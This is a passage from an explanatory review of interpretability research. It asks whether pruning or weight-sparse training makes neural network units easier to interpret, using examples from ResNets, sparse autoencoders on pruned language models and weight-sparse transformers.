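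The link to sentiment classification is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues tested LLaMA-7b, an earlier model, at eight levels of sparsity using another pruning method. Its accuracy on Yelp reviews was 50.0% with a tenth of the weights removed and 52.4% with half removed. Guessing gives about 50%, so pruning could hardly lower this model's accuracy. In other models, the result depended heavily on the calibration text, a small sample that the pruning method uses to measure activations before choosing which weights to remove. LLaMA-3-8b pruned with Wanda classified between 50.0% and 96.9% of Yelp reviews correctly, depending on the text. Pruning's effect on a neuron may also vary with the calibration text, so results from a single text are a poor basis for general claims.

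### Do old sparse autoencoders still work?

Because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, researchers often study combinations of neurons instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, called latents, and to reconstruct the original activations from them. Ideally, each latent has a single meaning even where the neurons do not. Only a few latents are active at once, and "sparse" refers to this activation sparsity, not to the number of weights that are zero.

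In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) tested whether an autoencoder trained on a dense model still works after that model is pruned. They removed half the weights from four language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, without retraining the models or the autoencoders. They compared magnitude pruning and Wanda with SparseGPT, which is designed to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2b, averaged over all its layers.

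| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (higher is better) | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Removal of a misleading cue (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Targeted effect on one concept (higher is better) | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The next two measures test whether switching off latents has the intended effect. The first checks whether switching off the latents for, say, gender stops a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession. The second checks whether switching off the latents for one concept affects that concept and no others. Absorption occurs when a general latent, such as one for words that start with S, doesn't activate on some of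 those words because more specific latents activate instead.

Magnitude pruning harmed the autoencoder most on the first three measures. It reduced explained variance by only a tenth but the targeted effect by 71%, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when its individual latents no longer work as researchers expect. Gupte and colleagues report that magnitude pruning did the most damage "without exception" on every measure and in every layer, but this is not true of their averages for absorption. Average absorption was slightly lower after every kind of pruning than before, and magnitude pruning did better on it than SparseGPT.

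Their explanation starts from how far pruning moves a layer's activations. If ΔW is the change in the weights and x the layer's input, they define perturbation energy as

ε² = E‖ΔW x‖²

which is the average squared change in the layer's output. They prove that the autoencoder's reconstruction error after pruning cannot exceed a limit that grows with ε². Consider a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually about 10 and a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually about 0.1. Removing the first changes the sum by about 1, while removing the second changes it by only 0.05. Magnitude pruning removes the first because it ignores the inputs, whereas Wanda would remove the second.

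This accounts for the gap between magnitude pruning and the other two methods. It explains the difference between Wanda and SparseGPT less well, since SparseGPT approximates ε² more closely but did worse on most measures in Gemma-2-2b. The middle layers' autoencoders degraded most, though pruning those layers directly caused the least perturbation. Gupte and colleagues suggest that changes from earlier layers accumulate there, but they acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet explain this result.

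The size of the effect varied between models. Magnitude pruning reduced explained variance from 0.948 to 0.559 in Pythia-70m, the smallest model, but only from 0.984 to 0.979 in Mistral-7b, where just three layers had autoencoders.

None of these scores shows whether pruning made neurons easier or harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron responds to both legal terms and cooking, and pruning removes the response to cooking. The neuron is now easier to interpret, but an autoencoder trained on the unpruned model may reconstruct it less accurately and score worse. Finding out whether the pruned model's features are clearer would require training a new autoencoder on it, which Gupte and colleagues leave for future work.

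The pruned models had also probably lost much of their ability. With half its weights removed evenly across layers, Gemma-2-2b had a perplexity of 212 under Wanda and 141 under SparseGPT. A perplexity of 212 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 212 equally likely ones. Working models of this size usually have a far lower perplexity. Removing fewer weights from the early layers and more from the later ones lowered perplexity to 148 and 98 respectively, which is still high. These results are therefore weak evidence about pruning that leaves performance intact.

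*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), another study that applies sparse autoencoders to pruned language models, describes this combination as largely unexplored. No known study counts the interpretable neurons in a language model before and after pruning, so Frankle and Bau's results cannot be compared with equivalent ones for language models.

### The experiments compared

Only the first three experiments in the table score how interpretable individual units are, and each uses a different measure. Networks trained to be sparse from the start are a separate case and do not appear here.

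| Network | What was pruned | Retraining | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Frankle and Bau) | Weights | Yes, after resetting to early values | Network dissection | Count flat until accuracy began to fall |
| ResNet-18 (*Concept-Monitor*) | Weights | None between the reset and labelling | CLIP-Dissect | Share of interpretable units rose |
| GoogLeNet (von Rad and Seuffert) | Weights, filters or input channels | Fine-tuning in most networks, none in others | MIS | Correlation of 0.092 with pruning rate |
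| ResNet and Inception (Ghosh and Batmanghelich) | Weights | Fine-tuning | Main concepts and heat maps for predictions | Both changed as accuracy fell |
| Two ResNets and two vision transformers (Cassano and colleagues) | Weights | Yes, from surviving trained values | Share of heat on the object | Best combined results at 15% and 25.8% sparsity in the ResNets; none in ViT-B/32 |
| Llama-2-7b (Ding and colleagues) | Half the weights | None | One neuron's activation on "badly" | Fell from 0.2112 to 0.0084 |
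| Four language models (Gupte and colleagues) | Half the weights | None | Performance of existing sparse autoencoders | Usually worse, especially after magnitude pruning |

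## Why might removing weights leave units as they were?

Hypothesis B assumes that a unit becomes clearer when it receives fewer weights. This assumption is doubtful, which may partly explain why the number of interpretable units in ResNet-50 stayed flat until accuracy fell. Several other explanations are possible, but researchers have tested few of them on pruned networks.

### A small fan-in does not make a unit clear

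Having few nonzero incoming weights is neither sufficient nor necessary for a unit to be monosemantic. Suppose a unit has only two, one from a unit that detects dogs and one from a unit that detects cars. It will be active for both, so it is polysemantic. Another unit might receive weights from hundreds of units that detect edges but be active only where the edges form the outline of a dog, which makes it monosemantic.

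Real detectors also combine many inputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Removing the weight from the tongue detector would make the unit slightly worse at finding dogs with their tongues out, but it wouldn't make the unit's meaning clearer. *Zoom In* studied an unpruned network, so units can be clear without a reduction in fan-in.

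Polysemantic units can have a separate set of inputs for each meaning. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, studied units near the end of three unpruned ResNets, including ResNet-50. They took the 100 images that activated a unit most and calculated how much each unit i in the layer below contributed to the activation of unit k:

R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i

Dreyer and colleagues calculated a lower unit's contribution to unit k by multiplying the lower unit's activation by the effect that a small change in it would have on unit k. They then grouped images with similar lists of contributions. One unit responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and the grouping separated the two, so they could treat that unit as two "virtual" units, each with its own circuit.

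To turn this unit into a pure dog detector, pruning would have to remove the weights that produce its response to mazes. There is no particular reason to expect those to be its smallest weights. If the network uses the response to mazes, removing those weights would also reduce accuracy.

### Two features and two units

A small invented network shows why pruning may leave mixed units in place. It receives two features, a and b, passes them through two hidden units and must output them unchanged. For simplicity, the units have no ReLU. In the pure version, the hidden units are h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and each passes its value to one output. This takes four nonzero weights, two in each layer, all equal to 1.

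The mixed version rotates the features by 45 degrees:

h₁ = 0.71a + 0.71b

h₂ = −0.71a + 0.71b

The output layer reverses the rotation by computing 0.71h₁ − 0.71h₂ for a and 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ for b. The rotation and its reversal together use eight nonzero weights, all of size 0.71.

Both versions give the same output, so training for accuracy does not favour either. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, does not favour either one, because that sum is 4 in both. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights would favour the pure version, where that sum is 4, compared with 5.7 in the other.

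Magnitude pruning has no basis for choosing among eight weights of equal size. Suppose it deletes the weight from b into h₁. The output changes from (a, b) to (a − 0.5b, 0.5b). Retraining can restore perfect accuracy by changing only the output weights, to 1.41h₁ for a and 1.41h₁ + 1.41h₂ for b. The first hidden unit now depends only on a, but the second still mixes a and b.

The repaired network has six nonzero weights, because the weight from h₂ to the first output is now zero. In general, the output layer must be the inverse of the hidden layer, and a 2 by 2 matrix has as many nonzero entries as its inverse. This leaves only three possibilities:

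| Nonzero weights used | Hidden units |
|---|---|
| 4 | Both pure |
| 6 | One pure, one mixed |
| 8 | Both mixed |

Both units must therefore be pure if the network can keep only four or five weights, but one can stay mixed if it can keep six or seven.

Equal mixtures are the hardest case for magnitude pruning. If the rotation were 10 degrees, the weights would have sizes of 0.98 and 0.17. Removing the four small weights would leave each unit with a single feature and reduce each output by only 3%, which retraining could correct. Elhage and colleagues found that many neurons in one of their toy networks had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones. These neurons are more like the 10-degree case, which gives Hypothesis B some support.

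But their network had more features than neurons, so a small weight might carry a secondary feature that had no neuron of its own. In a network with superposition like this, removing the small weight might damage the feature, and retraining would have to restore it elsewhere or leave the network without it. In the rotated network, by contrast, b still passes through h₂ after pruning removes its small weight into h₁.

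Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, also found that ordinary training does not push a network to keep separate tasks in separate neurons. They trained small networks on two families of tasks, where each task was to decide whether part of a string contained an odd or even number of ones. They then pruned the neurons that mattered least for one family, removing as many as they could while still recovering accuracy on that family with brief retraining. The pruned networks could often still do some of the other family's tasks, though this varied with the random seed.

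The results changed when the network was trained further on the wanted family before pruning, with a penalty that pushed each neuron's weights towards zero as a group. More neurons could then be removed, and the network no longer recovered the other family. This experiment removed neurons rather than individual weights, so it does not directly explain Frankle and Bau's result, but it shows that pruning can leave functions entangled unless training separates them first.

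### How many weights does a pruned unit keep?

Whether ResNet-50's weight budget was tight depends on how many incoming weights each unit kept. In the last layer of each block in the final group, a unit receives one weight from each of 512 channels. In the layer before it, each unit receives nine weights from each of 512 channels, one for every position in a 3 by 3 kernel. If pruning were even across layers and units, they would keep the following numbers:

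| Share remaining | Unit with 512 incoming weights | Unit with 4,608 incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | 86 | 773 |
| 10.7% | 55 | 495 |
| 2.8% | 14 | 130 |

Pruning may not remove weights evenly, so some units may have had far fewer incoming weights than these averages and others far more. But a typical unit probably still had dozens when accuracy began to fall. Reaching an average of two per unit would require removing 99.6% of the weights, which would take about 25 rounds of pruning, nine more than Frankle and Bau's graphs show.

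A unit with 86 incoming weights has enough connections to combine eyes, snouts, fur and tongues into a dog detector, and enough to respond to wheels and windows too. This could explain why the number of interpretable units neither rose nor fell early in pruning.

Pruned units also remain indirectly connected to most of the network. Suppose a unit keeps 55 of its 512 inputs, and each of those inputs keeps 495 of its own 4,608 weights. If the weights were removed at random, each input would still connect to about 64% of the 512 channels in the previous layer, and the chance that a given channel connected to none of the 55 inputs would be practically zero. Removing nine-tenths of the weights would therefore weaken the paths between units without separating the units into independent groups. Magnitude pruning is not random, so it might separate them more than random removal would.

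A network with far fewer weights per unit might behave differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which as few as one in a thousand weights was nonzero. They argue that a neuron with only a few connections is less able to spread a concept over several channels. The two-feature example relies on the same reasoning, but these models had far fewer connections per neuron than ResNet-50 had while it was still accurate.

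### Activity that bypasses the pruned weights

ResNets have skip connections, which carry a block's input past its weights. If x is the input to a block and F(x) is what its weighted layers compute, the block's output is

y = ReLU(x + F(x))

Pruning a residual block removes weights from F, the block's weighted layers, but leaves the direct copy of the block's input x intact. Suppose a channel enters the last block with an activation of 3 on dogs and 0 elsewhere, and the block's weights add 0.4 on dogs. The output on dogs is 3.4 before pruning. If pruning removed all 512 of the unit's incoming weights in that block, the output on dogs would still be about 3, so the unit would keep its label.

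The first block of ResNet-50's final group is an exception. It increases the number of channels from 1,024 to 2,048, so its skip path has its own weights, which pruning can remove. The skip paths in the other two blocks of the group copy their inputs directly.

Skip connections could let a unit keep its activity despite losing weights in one block, because they copy activity from earlier blocks. But pruning removed weights from those blocks too, and Frankle and Bau retrained the whole network after each round. Skip connections don't explain why retraining produced a dog detector in an earlier block again.

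No experiment has isolated the effect of skip connections on the number of interpretable units after pruning. If skip connections were the main reason that number stayed flat, we would expect a clearer change in GoogLeNet, which has none. Von Rad and Seuffert found no clear relationship between pruning and the MIS of GoogLeNet's units, but their result was too imprecise to settle the question.

### Pruning does not add units

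Superposition may limit what pruning can do. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that if a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Weight pruning doesn't change the number of neurons, and if accuracy also stays the same, the network probably still needs most of the same features. In that case, the layer would still have too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

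There is some evidence for a shortage of units in image networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to curves at angles between those of the known curve units. Researchers had missed these features when they looked only at single units. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), Kong, Subramanian and colleagues found that spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more units reduced interference between features, which suggests that the number of units matters separately from the number of weights.

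There is also a lower limit on how many weights a network needs. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. For 1,000 outputs, that is roughly 100 neurons and 10,000 parameters, ignoring constant factors. A network pruned below its limit could no longer compute all its outputs. Without the constant factors, the proof can't be used to predict when ResNet-50 would reach that point, but it is consistent with Frankle and Bau's finding that interpretable units and accuracy began to decline together.

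However, the shortage of neurons only sets a minimum on how many features the average unit must help represent. Suppose 2,048 units represent 4,000 features. If each feature is spread over 50 units, the average unit contributes to about 98 features. If pruning reduced the spread to five units per feature, the average would fall to about ten, and with one unit per feature it would be about two. Superposition therefore doesn't explain why pruning would fail to make units less polysemantic, even though it does explain why pruning can't make every unit monosemantic.

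Polysemanticity can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of features that lie at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. The 45-degree mixture above is such a case, with two features and two units. Random initialisation, which Lecomte and colleagues studied, is another cause. The superposition argument does not apply in these cases, because pruning could in principle produce pure units without losing any features if it removed the right weights.

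### Are some weights only by-products?

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give a reason to expect that removing some connections would help. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, they argue that when a network stores features in superposition, it also acquires useless connections between features, which they call "interference weights".

The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five features in two dimensions, is a simple example. The toy network's task is to reproduce each feature, so each should connect only to itself. These five connections have a strength of 1. But five features overlap when they share two dimensions, which creates twenty unwanted connections. Ten join neighbouring features with a strength of 0.31, and ten join non-neighbouring features with a strength of −0.81.

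Olah and colleagues trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, which has 10,000 connections between features, of which only 100 are wanted. They then trained it again from a different random seed. The wanted connections were strongly positive in both networks, but the unwanted connections in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests that the unwanted connections are accidents of a particular training run. If they are noise, removing them should leave a clearer network, much as Hypothesis B predicts.

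However, these connections are "virtual weights", products of the network's actual weights. In the pentagon, ten actual weights produce all 25 virtual ones, so pruning cannot remove one virtual weight and leave the others unchanged. Suppose the first two features have the coordinates (1, 0) and (0.31, 0.95). Magnitude pruning would first delete the smallest nonzero weight, 0.31, moving the second feature to (0, 0.95). This reduces its interference with the first feature from 0.31 to zero, but increases its interference with the third feature, at (−0.81, 0.59), from 0.31 to 0.56.

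Size doesn't reliably distinguish wanted virtual weights from unwanted ones either. In a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that the two kinds overlapped in size. They call their results very preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a trained one-layer language model. They expanded its 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They then estimated how much a virtual weight affects the model's predictions, and whether removing it improves or worsens those predictions. For the token "IN", the largest direct virtual weight to an output favoured "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text, so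 that weight could only make predictions worse.

Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect on predictions raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing virtual weights by size raised the loss much more. But tens of millions of virtual weights remained after filtering, and Turner and colleagues doubt that filtering alone will produce a sparse model that people can read.

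They also point out that removing a single virtual weight does not correspond to any change in the original weights. Their result therefore shows that a trained model can contain many connections that add little or do harm, but it does not show that ordinary pruning would remove them. Interference weights have more to do with circuits than with unit labels.

### Did the measures miss a change?

The units may have become clearer in ways that network dissection could not detect, since it can classify a polysemantic unit as interpretable and uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. *Curve Detectors* reports that the curve units of InceptionV1 are active at about 10% of positions, so dissection would use only about one in twenty of the positions where such a unit is active.

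The changes that magnitude pruning seems best able to make are also the ones network dissection is least likely to detect. In the 10-degree mixture, the first unit's activation is 0.98a + 0.17b. Suppose a and b each range from 0 to 1 and rarely occur together. Feature b alone can never raise the activation above 0.17, so the unit's highest activations will nearly all come from a, and network dissection would give it the label for a. After pruning removes the weight of 0.17, the unit no longer responds to b, but its label stays the same. MIS would probably miss the change too, since it also relies on extreme activations.

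Still, network dissection can detect large changes, as it did when Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer. If pruning had turned many equally mixed units into pure ones, the number of interpretable units would probably have risen. Coarse measures could therefore miss a modest improvement, or one confined to weaker activations, but they are less likely to miss a large one.

### How well supported are the explanations?

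| Explanation | Evidence | Tested on units of pruned networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Units keep enough weights to stay mixed | Two-feature example and fan-in estimate | No; Frankle and Bau give no fan-in |
| Magnitude pruning does not select the weights that mix features | Two-feature example; separate circuits in unpruned ResNets (Dreyer and colleagues) | No |
| Skip connections preserve activity | Design of ResNet-50 | No |
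| Pruning does not relieve a shortage of units | Theory, toy networks and features found in InceptionV1 | No |
| The measures miss changes | Known polysemantic units that pass network dissection; different thresholds | Only in part; no one has rescored the pruned ResNet-50 units with a finer measure |

The table omits interference weights because they are a reason to expect an improvement. Researchers have demonstrated them in toy networks and one small language model, but have not shown that pruning actual weights removes them.

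The first two explanations together require the fewest assumptions. Magnitude pruning did not select weights to make units pure, and if ResNet-50's units still had dozens of incoming weights when accuracy began to fall, nothing forced them to become pure. This could be true with or without superposition, but it depends on the fan-in estimate, which anyone with the pruned networks could check by counting each unit's nonzero incoming weights.

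## Do networks trained with very sparse weights have clearer units?

If the units of the pruned ResNet-50 stayed mixed because each still had dozens of incoming weights, networks with far fewer weights per unit might have clearer units. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such weight-sparse language models, which perform simple tasks with much smaller circuits than ordinary models do. But the researchers measured circuit size and did not count interpretable units, so their results answer only part of the question.

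### Training with a limit on nonzero weights

The networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, whose entries are called residual channels. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The remaining layers, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), contain the neurons and process each token separately. Most of Gao and colleagues' models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they learn to predict the next token of Python code.

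Training starts from a dense network. After each step, the researchers keep the k largest weights in every matrix, by absolute value, and set the others to zero:

W ← top_k(W + ΔW)

Here ΔW is the ordinary training update. They lower k gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

Every weight still receives an update, unlike in pruning, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix may keep three nonzero weights, and they are currently 0.50, 0.30 and 0.02. If the next update moves a zeroed weight to 0.03 and leaves the others unchanged, the 0.03 weight is kept and the 0.02 weight is set to zero. The network can therefore gain useful connections throughout training.

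Gao and colleagues add two rules that matter for the comparison with pruning. They avoid leaving a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, since such neurons often stop responding to anything. At many points in the network, they also keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The models therefore have sparse activations as well as sparse weights, although the limit on activations is much milder.

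### Smaller circuits

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. One task is to decide whether a string in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. They fixed every other node at its average activation over the training data, which removes any information it carried about the current input.

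The remaining nodes had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The researchers then counted the circuit's edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Their main measure of interpretability is this count averaged over the tasks.

At any given task loss, the weight-sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. Disabling only the few nodes in the sparse model's circuit severely damaged performance, so the tasks depended on those nodes.

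Counting edges automatically favours sparse models to some extent. If a circuit has 20 nodes in one layer and 20 in the next, a dense model has 400 edges between them. If only 5% of those weights were nonzero, there would be 20 edges, but the circuit would have just as many nodes, and they would not necessarily be any clearer.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on small models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So counting edges does not fully explain the smaller circuits, but the size of the advantage depends on the task.

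Making a given model's weights sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. In a lay summary of the paper, Gao and colleagues describe their networks as having many more neurons and far fewer connections per neuron, so their method relies on width as well as sparsity.

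Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware processes dense matrices faster. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its dense-matrix circuitry, but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip, which handles scattered weights better. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge.

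### The quotation-mark circuit

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training code, a string often begins with a bracket and a quotation mark, which the model reads as a single token. At the end of the string, the model has to produce the matching quotation mark.

In the first step, an early MLP layer turns the opening token into two signals. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it indicates that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates which kind.

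In the second step, an attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, carries this information forward. Each head gives every earlier token a key, compares the keys with a query from the current token, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Here the first signal supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is nearly constant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1, the key is 4 for the opening quotation mark, and the keys of three other tokens are 0. The opening mark then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 95%, of the head's attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs about +0.95 after a double mark, which makes a closing double mark more likely, and about −0.95 after a single mark, which makes a closing single mark more likely.

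The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The others may matter on other inputs. A circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested is less self-contained. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

Still, the researchers understood the nesting circuit well enough to predict how it would fail. One of its channels averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make a nested list look like a flat one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The three circuits studied by hand are favourable cases, because the researchers chose them for looking simple and spent about a day on each.

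### How clear are individual nodes?

Nodes in a small circuit can also serve unrelated functions on other inputs, so Gao and colleagues checked the activations of the nodes in the quotation-mark circuit across all the training data. One node's activation matched its role almost exactly. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero everywhere else. But they chose this node as a good example, and report that some but not all of the nodes they checked are exactly monosemantic.

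They also displayed a random selection of residual channels, excluding dead ones, and described them as "somewhat interpretable". They added that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. They did not score these channels or show a matching sample from a dense model, so we can't tell from them whether weight sparsity made nodes clearer. In the circuits for harder tasks, the researchers still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though they judged this much less common than in dense models.

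A more systematic result concerns how concentrated the activations are. As weights became sparser, the activations of residual channels had higher kurtosis, a statistic that is large when most values are close to the average and a few are extreme. For a channel that is 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest,

kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

This gives 1 if the channel is active on half the tokens and 98 if it is active on 1% of them. However, a channel active on 1% of tokens could respond to legal terms in half of those cases and cooking terms in the other half. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found that rarely active units in its image networks were no easier to understand.

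Another experiment gave a less favourable result. Gao and colleagues replaced each circuit node's range of activations with just two values and measured how much worse the circuit performed. This should do little harm if each node only signals whether a concept is present. When total size was fixed, models with *more* nonzero weights generally lost less performance, which is the opposite of the trend for circuit size. The results were noisy, and a node can be understandable even if it has more than two levels. One node in the nesting circuit has three, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. But the experiment is a reason not to use circuit size as a measure of how clear the nodes are.

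A label that fits a node in an extracted circuit may also fail to fit that node in the full model. Drori found a node that was negative on female names in the extracted circuit but positive on male names in the original network. The extraction method could also find a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after sentences with male names and "when" after sentences with female ones. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

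These problems come from how researchers extract circuits, and Drori does not take them as evidence against weight-sparse training. The two extraction methods also differed in that Drori set unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Even so, researchers still need to check a label in the intact network, as Gao and colleagues did for the quotation-mark nodes.

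### Sparse weights or sparse activations?

In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao separates three properties. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others, and weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if the neurons and residual channels are themselves the features. If a neuron instead represents five features, a single weight still connects all five to whatever comes next. A study of units would have to establish something close to Gao's condition.

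Since Gao and colleagues limited both weights and activations, either limit could have helped. To test this, they changed one setting at a time and measured the model's loss and circuit size. Changing the number of nonzero weights improved one but worsened the other, while increasing the total number of weights improved both. Tightening the limit on activations improved the balance between loss and circuit size at first, but past a certain point other settings gave better results.

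The limit on activations therefore contributes to the smaller circuits. It is unclear how much of the 16-fold difference it explains, partly because the paper does not say whether the dense model had the same limit. Gao and colleagues also cite this experiment as a sign that sparse weights let more activations be nonzero without features becoming polysemantic. That may be right, but circuit size is only indirect evidence for it.

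Activation sparsity can make neurons clearer without weight sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on children's stories. Their main model has dense weights, but in each MLP layer only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons may be nonzero for any token.

They then scored 100 random neurons from each of several models. A language model read the texts that most strongly activated each neuron and wrote a description of it. It then had to use only that description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

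| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Activation-sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

This experiment measures units directly and compares models at equal width and at equal loss. Width alone seems to help a little, while the limit on activations helps much more. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. Each model was trained only once, but the difference between 0.667 and 0.866 is well outside the margins of error for the samples.

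The limit here allows only one activation in 1,024 to be nonzero, which is far stricter than the one in four allowed in the weight-sparse models. The result therefore can't show that the milder limit would make units clear by itself, but it does show that a study of sparse weights needs to control for sparse activations. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a weight-sparse model with no limit on activations, but they used it to compare circuits, not to score its units.

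### Reading a single weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters. They chose random nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. They set each one to zero in turn, ran the model over a large body of text and noted where its predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 descriptions from those passages, each a short program that checks a token and its neighbours, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

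To score a description f, they compare four losses. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L_off the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere. L_f is the loss when the weight is active only where f holds, and L_not-f is the loss when it is active only where f does not hold. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not-f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

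Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Restoring it only on digits lowers the loss to 2.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere except on digits lowers the loss only to 2.0009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score for "digits" is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9.

A description that holds for every token would score a perfect 1, because restoring the weight everywhere restores the original model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any description that holds for more than half of all tokens. They call a weight interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75. This standard is fairly lenient, since a description could pass by covering half the tokens and accounting for three-quarters of the weight's effect.

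The best of 100 descriptions may fit the original text by luck, so the researchers scored it again on new text. Their strictest figure, the robust rate, includes only weights whose average score over ten further samples is above the threshold and reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed each version of the test.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Robust rate |
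|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models came out ahead on every version, and they stayed ahead when the researchers changed the threshold or used other language models to write the descriptions. The absolute rates are less stable, as they varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. (The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns.)

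The gap also depends on how strict the test is. Drori's sparse model had about twice as many interpretable weights as the dense one on a single new sample, but more than six times as many by the robust rate. Scores in the dense models changed more from sample to sample. One likely reason is that a single weight in a dense model usually has so little effect that the effect is hard to measure. But small effects cannot be the whole explanation, because the sparse models also had higher rates among weights with effects of similar size.

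Some weights may have failed only because the descriptions were too simple. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when a description could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when it could also refer to the eight tokens before it. A quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so telling the two apart requires the earlier tokens.

### Drori's pair of models

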